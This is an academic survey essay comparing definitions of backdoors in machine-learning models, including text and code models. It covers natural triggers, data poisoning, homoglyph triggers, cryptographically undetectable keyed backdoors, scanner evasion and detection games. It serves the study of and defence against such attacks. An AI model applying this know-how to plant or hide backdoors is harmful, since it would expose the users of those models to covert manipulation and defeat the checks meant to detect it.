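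The trigger for flipping a negative review to positive was "compelling refreshing refreshing", placed at the start. The rest of the example complains about a clumsy cliché and a frosty performance, so most readers would probably still call it negative. But the three added words are praise, which a classifier of film reviews is supposed to take into account. Unlike "tomatoes", they are real evidence of sentiment, though the model gives them too much weight.

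This matters more for longer triggers. The study allowed up to ten words, and some of its reviews are only a sentence long. Adding ten words of praise to a short complaint makes a mixed review, which people might label differently. A tester could repeat the search with a vocabulary that excludes words of praise and blame. If the success rate stayed high, it would be due to triggers made of words that, like "tomatoes", express neither.

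Tao and colleagues found triggers within the ten-word limit that had success rates above 80% on all 14 models. A single word had a success rate of 84.78% on one film-review classifier, and triggers of two to six words had rates above 90% on the news classifiers. The news triggers could have the same problem, since a reader might also hesitate about the topic if the target were sport and the inserted words were names of football clubs.

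Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no width and letters from different alphabets that look the same on screen. If someone replaces the "e" in "terrible" with its Cyrillic lookalike, a reader sees no difference, but a classifier may treat the result as an unknown word. Attackers have used such characters to plant backdoors, and these triggers have perfect perception stability for anyone reading the screen. A program that converts lookalike letters to their standard forms before classification would defeat triggers that use them.

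At the other extreme, one planted attack paraphrases every sentence to fit a fixed grammatical pattern. In Tao and colleagues' example, a sentence praising a film's complex ideas and the feelings that deepen them becomes "When they do, there is a substance of complex ideas." The paraphrase loses the feelings and much of the praise. Anyone measuring the success rate of such a trigger therefore needs to check that the meaning has survived.

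Tao and colleagues searched the 14 models only for inserted words and left invisible characters and paraphrase to future work. The style experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that paraphrase can work on clean models too.

The two code models in the 2022 preprint by Tao and colleagues also had natural backdoors. One compares compiled programs and the other predicts function names. Inserting five instructions was enough for a success rate above 80%. For code, whether the program still does the same thing may be a better standard than a reader's impression, and testers can partly check this by running the program.

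Research on natural backdoors, which occur in models nobody tampered with, has grown slowly. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines how they arise in different coding tasks. It describes existing work as limited and cites one other study that found them in code models. The TrojAI researchers found very few studies of natural backdoors in large language models. Their own experiments in this area compared the internal activity of clean and deliberately poisoned models, so the results do not show how common natural triggers are.

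## Whether a backdoor must be planted

Tao and colleagues count a weakness as a backdoor whether or not anybody planted it, because they focus on the harm it can cause. A car that misreads a stop sign because of a sticker is equally dangerous whether the sticker exploits poisoned training data or a flaw that arose by accident in honest training. The definition is also practical, because someone who downloads a model can test how it behaves but usually can't check who trained it, on what data and why.

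The argument about harm assumes that an attacker already has the trigger, but whether they do depends on the backdoor's origin. A poisoner knows the trigger when the model is delivered, while a natural trigger does no damage until somebody finds it. Finding it is a small obstacle for a public model such as VGG16, since anyone can run the search, and a larger one when the owner keeps the weights private. A planted backdoor is also evidence against the supplier, whose other models may be unsafe as well.

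Another objection is that the word "backdoor" usually implies that someone deliberately created the vulnerability and knows how to exploit it. Software engineers have argued about this for longer than machine-learning researchers have.

### Backdoors and vulnerabilities in software

Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, make intent part of the definition. A backdoor is an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to privileged functions or information. It has four parts, which one of their examples, a D-Link home router, illustrates:

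- an input source, here the network connection;
- a trigger, here a check for one particular string in the text with which a web browser identifies itself;
- a payload, here a jump past the normal login;
- a privileged state, here being logged in as a legitimate user.

Part of the string, read backwards, is "edit by 04882 joel backdoor", so nobody could mistake this for an accident.

To express intent formally, Thomas and Francillon compare the system as the developer conceives it, as it really is, and as the user expects it to be. A backdoor exists in the developer's conception and in the real system, but not in the user's expectations. An accidental vulnerability exists only in the real system. This gives them three categories:

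- an intentional backdoor, where the code leads explicitly from trigger to payload, as with a password written into the program;
- a deniable backdoor, which looks like a bug, although there are non-technical grounds for suspecting intent;
- an accidental vulnerability, where there is no evidence of intent.

They concede that a deniable backdoor and an accidental vulnerability are technically indistinguishable. If a programmer leaves out a length check, an overlong password can overwrite part of the computer's memory, and the flaw is the same whether the programmer was careless or malicious. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of who changed the code and when. Manufacturers' accounts are of limited use because many describe their backdoors as leftover debugging tools.

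Other definitions differ on whether a backdoor must be planted. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) also requires intent, along with tests of consent and access. *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* (Wysopal and Eng, 2008) describes backdoors as a way of bypassing authentication or other security controls and does not mention intent. Ordinary usage therefore favours requiring that someone planted the backdoor, but does not settle the question.

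Intent is even harder to establish in neural networks. A poisoned classifier consists of weights, as an honestly trained one does, with no line of code that checks for a yellow square. Unless the training data or records survive, a planted backdoor in a network is at best "deniable" in Thomas and Francillon's sense.

Tao and colleagues use the term "backdoor vulnerability", but Thomas and Francillon distinguish backdoors from vulnerabilities. In software terms, the image patch for the untampered VGG16 is an exploit for an accidental vulnerability. Much of the disagreement is therefore about naming. Whether someone planted the backdoor matters more, because several mathematical results about backdoors hold only for planted ones.

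### A backdoor with a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly sells applicants instructions for altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

Their definition covers classifiers with two labels, −1 and 1, and consists of a pair of algorithms:

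- Backdoor takes training data and returns a classifier h̃ and a key, bk;
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x'.

For every x in a chosen set S, the altered input must satisfy

‖x − x'‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x') = −h̃(x)

So the change is small under some norm and flips the label. Once the key is fixed, Activate is a fixed function of x, so it can serve as the trigger function g in Tao and colleagues' definition. Suppose the bank's classifier correctly refuses 95% of the applications it should refuse, and S includes all of them. Activate then turns those 95% into approvals, which meets the exploitability condition with the zero-one loss and τ = 0.05. The size limit γ replaces the human label, as in a regulation space.

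The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the models that Backdoor produces from those of an honest training algorithm, Train. For any such program A, which outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor,

|P(A(h̃) = 1) − P(A(h) = 1)| ≤ a negligible amount

Here h is an honestly trained model. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a size parameter n, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. A scanner that flags 30% of honest models would therefore flag almost exactly 30% of backdoored ones. Undetectability is white-box if it holds even when A can read all the weights, and black-box if A can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

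Non-replicability is a separate property, which means that seeing altered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key produce new ones. Thomas and Francillon mention a software counterpart, flaws that the US National Security Agency classifies as "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us".

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main theorems about such backdoors:

- If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then every training procedure has a backdoor that is non-replicable and black-box undetectable.
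- If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, then a training method called Random Fourier Features has a backdoor that is white-box undetectable. For inputs made of d numbers and any chosen ε > 0, Activate changes about d^ε of the numbers, and the L2 norm of the change is also about d^ε.

With a million numbers per input and ε = 0.25, d^ε is about 32. Most cryptographers believe both assumptions. But the white-box backdoor is easy to replicate, because anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can alter others in the same way. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and hard to replicate.

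Under this definition, whether a model is backdoored depends on how it was produced. The same weights could in principle come from Train or from Backdoor, but someone holds a key only if the weights came from Backdoor.

Yet the formal text allows ordinary adversarial weakness to count as an undetectable backdoor, because it does not require the key to be secret and lets the key include the model itself. As under Tao and colleagues' definition, a program that computes a new adversarial example for each input can therefore qualify. Let Backdoor be Train, let the key be the model, and let Activate be that program. If the program always succeeds on every x in S, Backdoor and Activate together meet the definition. The backdoor is undetectable because the two training algorithms are identical, and non-replicable because anyone who has the model can already alter inputs without help.

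Goldwasser and colleagues write that anyone may be able to exploit natural adversarial examples, whereas their backdoors need a key that only the malicious trainer and friends have. The definitions capture this difference best when honest training produces models with no adversarial examples. A non-replicable backdoor then gives every input an adversarial example that nobody can find without the key.

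### Hiding a backdoor in a pretrained network

Random Fourier Features networks have a single hidden layer, unlike the deep networks used in practice. In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues extended the white-box guarantee to pretrained image classifiers with several layers.

They first needed something to compare a backdoored model with, because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training of a deep network produces. They took a clean pretrained model and added random noise to some of its weights, too little to change many of its answers. Models made in this way are the clean reference. Their main theorem assumes that a problem called Sparse PCA is hard. The problem is to tell plain random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction, where the direction involves only a few coordinates. If so, then for every efficient program G,

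|P(G(backdoored model) = 1) − P(G(reference model) = 1)| → 0

as the layers grow wider. This is weaker than the guarantee in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems, since the difference need not become negligible, and the theorem gives no figure for a network of a particular size. In experiments, Choudhary and colleagues ran three scanners and measured how much more often each flagged backdoored models than reference models. The average gap was 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

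The theorem implies that an efficient search for a trigger must succeed about as often on the clean reference as on the backdoored model. It doesn't rule out finding triggers, and if both models have natural ones, a search may well find them in both.

Choudhary and colleagues' account of a clean model is ambiguous about whether a backdoor must be planted. They say a clean classifier does its intended job and is not susceptible to an "attacker-planted trigger", but they also call this condition "purely behavioral". Two classifiers that label every input identically are therefore either both clean or both not, even if an honest trainer produced one and an attacker planted the trigger in the other.

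They applied each trigger to the clean model as well as to the backdoored one. On most types of network, the clean model rarely gave the target label. But on a clean vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 18.6%, with a standard deviation of 35.5 percentage points over ten runs. The largest of ten non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares divided by their sum, which here is about 14,800 / 186, or 80. So in at least one run, the trigger worked about 80% of the time or more on a model that nobody had tampered with.

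The trigger changed each pixel value by at most 24 out of 255, so most people would probably have given the altered images the same labels as the originals. Under Tao and colleagues' definition, that clean model very likely has a natural backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the trigger's successes to the natural rate at which altered images are classified as the target class, and they count any alarm on a reference model as a false positive.

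### Room to memorise

Manoj and Blum, who require that a patch leave the true label unchanged, ask when poisoning can work at all. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, Manoj (2025) introduces their answer with an example in which an attacker poisons a spam filter so that it lets through any spam with an inconspicuous mark. The filter can do this only if it is able to learn a rule about marked emails in addition to everything it needs for ordinary ones.

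A linear classifier shows where that room comes from. Suppose each input is three numbers, and the classifier outputs the sign of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

In real data, x₁ lies between −5 and 5, x₃ is always 0, and the true label is the sign of x₁. The patch sets x₃ to 10.

| Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | Real inputs | Patched inputs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | All correct | All correct |
| (1, 0, 1) | All correct | All positive |
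| (1, 0, −1) | All correct | All negative |

The value of w₃ does not affect the classifier's output on real inputs, so an attacker can choose it to control the output on patched inputs without any loss of accuracy. The corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used in their digit attack is also an unused direction, because it is dark in every original image.

Memorization capacity measures this freedom. It is the largest number k of non-overlapping sets of inputs to which the available classifiers can assign any combination of labels while still agreeing with the true labeller on real data with probability 1. If each input has d numbers but real data occupies only s dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s, which in the example is 3 − 2 = 1. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, the capacity is zero if real data has some probability of falling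 in every part of the space, because changing the label of any region would then cause mistakes on real inputs.

Manoj and Blum prove that an attack is possible if the capacity is at least 1 for the sets of inputs that the allowed patches create, and impossible if it is 0. They assume a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, so poisoned examples can be a tiny share of a large dataset. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once.

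Capacity is a property of the learning task and the type of model, not of any particular trained model. High capacity means that poisoning could succeed, whether or not anyone has tried it.

The linear example also suggests how a natural backdoor, one that nobody planned, can arise. In honest training data, x₃ is 0 in every example, so a training method that adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss never adjusts w₃. Unless the method also shrinks unused weights, w₃ stays at its random starting value. If that value is 0.6 and w₁ ends up at 1, setting x₃ to 10 adds 6 to the total and makes every label positive, the same result as after poisoning.

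### Hats, antlers and tennis balls

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender with access to the training data cannot recognise the planted examples without further assumptions, because a trigger is just another feature of the data.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. People do photograph cats in hats, so a dataset with many such photographs could have the same effect without an attacker. Some features work as triggers without any change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images of other things makes models more likely to answer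 "deer".

Human labels would settle part of the question. A dog in a hat is still a dog, so a model that calls it a cat is wrong. If a picture contains a tennis ball, "tennis ball" is a more defensible answer. But the labels can't show whether an attacker or a photographer put the hats on the cats.

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore add an assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the average output of models trained on exactly k images with the feature, measured on other images that have it. They use an output that is higher when the model is more confident in the image's given label. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more training image:

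s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the average output is 2.00 when 100 training images contain a red square and 2.03 when 101 do, the red square's strength at 100 is 0.03. The assumption is that a trigger appearing in p images is stronger, by at least some margin δ, than every other feature that appears in p images. The strengths are compared at a fixed fraction of p because they are estimated from models trained on random subsets of the data.

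If δ is large enough compared with the error in the estimated strengths, the poisoned images are guaranteed to be the unique solution to an optimisation problem that a defender can write down. Solving it exactly takes too long, so the defence uses an approximate search, removes the 10% of training images that look most suspicious (20% in one experiment), and retrains the classifier. In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 10.7–75.6% to 83.1–85.1%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

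The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature failed at first in one of the eight cases. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, and Khaddaj and colleagues estimated the strength of each feature from models trained on random halves of it. Each half had so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When they used random 30% subsets instead, the trigger was the strongest feature.

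They defend the assumption by arguing that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one. This is close to Tao and colleagues' position, since it ranks features by what an attacker could do with them and not by who put them there. The assumption also means that the method can't certify a dataset as clean, because it would still remove 10% of the images from untampered data, starting with those that contain the strongest natural features.

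### Which model came first

Christiano and colleagues approach the problem as a game, and their rules show how much depends on knowing which model is the original. In Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the game goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which gives each input the label 0 or 1.
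2. The game draws one input x\* at random from the distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* that disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs, but does disagree on x\*.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The attacker must choose f before seeing x\*. Otherwise, the attacker could pick an f that outputs 1 only on x\* and an f\* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. In either case, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with a different input on which it outputs 0, so no defender could do better than guess. The attacker would have removed a backdoor instead of adding one, but which function came first cannot be determined from the two functions.

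With the trigger drawn at random after the choice of f, defence becomes possible. How well it can work depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign labels in every possible combination. A straight line that divides a plane in two, for example, can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can't do this for any four, so its VC dimension is 3. The highest probability with which a defender can win is

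max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the defender loses only about one game in a thousand, up to that factor. With an ε of one in a thousand, the formula may guarantee no more than guessing.

The defender wins by learning from the suspect model. A small sample of the model's labels is unlikely to include any that the attacker changed, so the defender uses the sample to predict the label of the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote differs from the model's label. This can take an impractical amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of programs.

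Unlike a scanner, the defender in this game has the advantage of a particular input to suspect. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that examining the model alone may not be enough to detect a backdoor.

### Three cases under seven definitions

The definitions differ most clearly on three cases: a yellow square planted by poisoning, the patch that works on the untampered VGG16, and a secret-key backdoor that a trainer has hidden in the weights.

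| Definition | Poisoned patch | Patch on untampered VGG16 | Hidden keyed backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor |
| Thomas and Francillon | Backdoor | Accidental vulnerability | Backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Backdoor, if the change is within γ | No backdoor | Undetectable backdoor |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Outside the formal definition | Clean | Undetectable backdoor |
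| Manoj and Blum | Backdoor attack | No attack | No data poisoning |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Backdoor attack | Natural feature | No data poisoning |
| Christiano and colleagues | Only if a random input can be the trigger | No original to compare with | Only if a random input can be the trigger |

The entries for Tao and colleagues assume that people would still give the altered images their original labels. Only their definition includes the VGG16 patch. Choudhary and colleagues' formal definition excludes the yellow square because their trigger adds the same slight change to every image, while the square is a sticker that replaces some pixels entirely. Manoj and Blum, and Khaddaj and colleagues, study attacks through training data, so neither definition covers a backdoor that a trainer plants by editing the weights directly.

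The keyed backdoor undermines one advantage of Tao and colleagues' definition, which is that anyone can test a model against it. The model has a backdoor vulnerability under this definition because a suitable trigger function exists, but a tester without the key may have no practical way to find that function.

### When an alarm is a mistake

Suppose someone scans 100 models, of which 10 have planted patches. The scanner finds a working patch in 9 of those 10 models and in 60 of the 90 untampered ones, and none of the patches changes the labels people give. Under Tao and colleagues' definition, all 69 alarms are correct. If a backdoor has to be planted, 60 of the alarms are wrong, so the false-positive rate is 67% and only 13% of the alarms are correct.

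Changing the scanner to improve one score can worsen the other. *Neural Cleanse*, for example, flags a model only if one class's trigger is unusually small compared with the others. This makes sense for finding planted patches, because it ignores the model's normal level of weakness. But a model with an equally effective patch for every class would pass, although it is more dangerous than a model with only one.

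Which scanner errors matter depends on what the user has to decide. A carmaker choosing whether to install a sign classifier needs to know about every trigger that works, so an alarm on an untampered model is useful if someone can reproduce the attack. A platform deciding whether to ban a supplier needs evidence of tampering. A working trigger alone does not provide it, because Tao and colleagues found one in every untampered model they searched. The platform would have to examine how the supplier trained the model. That examination could still miss the white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, which requires changing only the random numbers the training algorithm uses, so the supplier would also have to prove that it generated those numbers honestly.

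The carmaker can also try to remove the danger without knowing its source. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, that change has little effect, whether it exploits a planted backdoor or a natural weakness. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that responds to larger changes.
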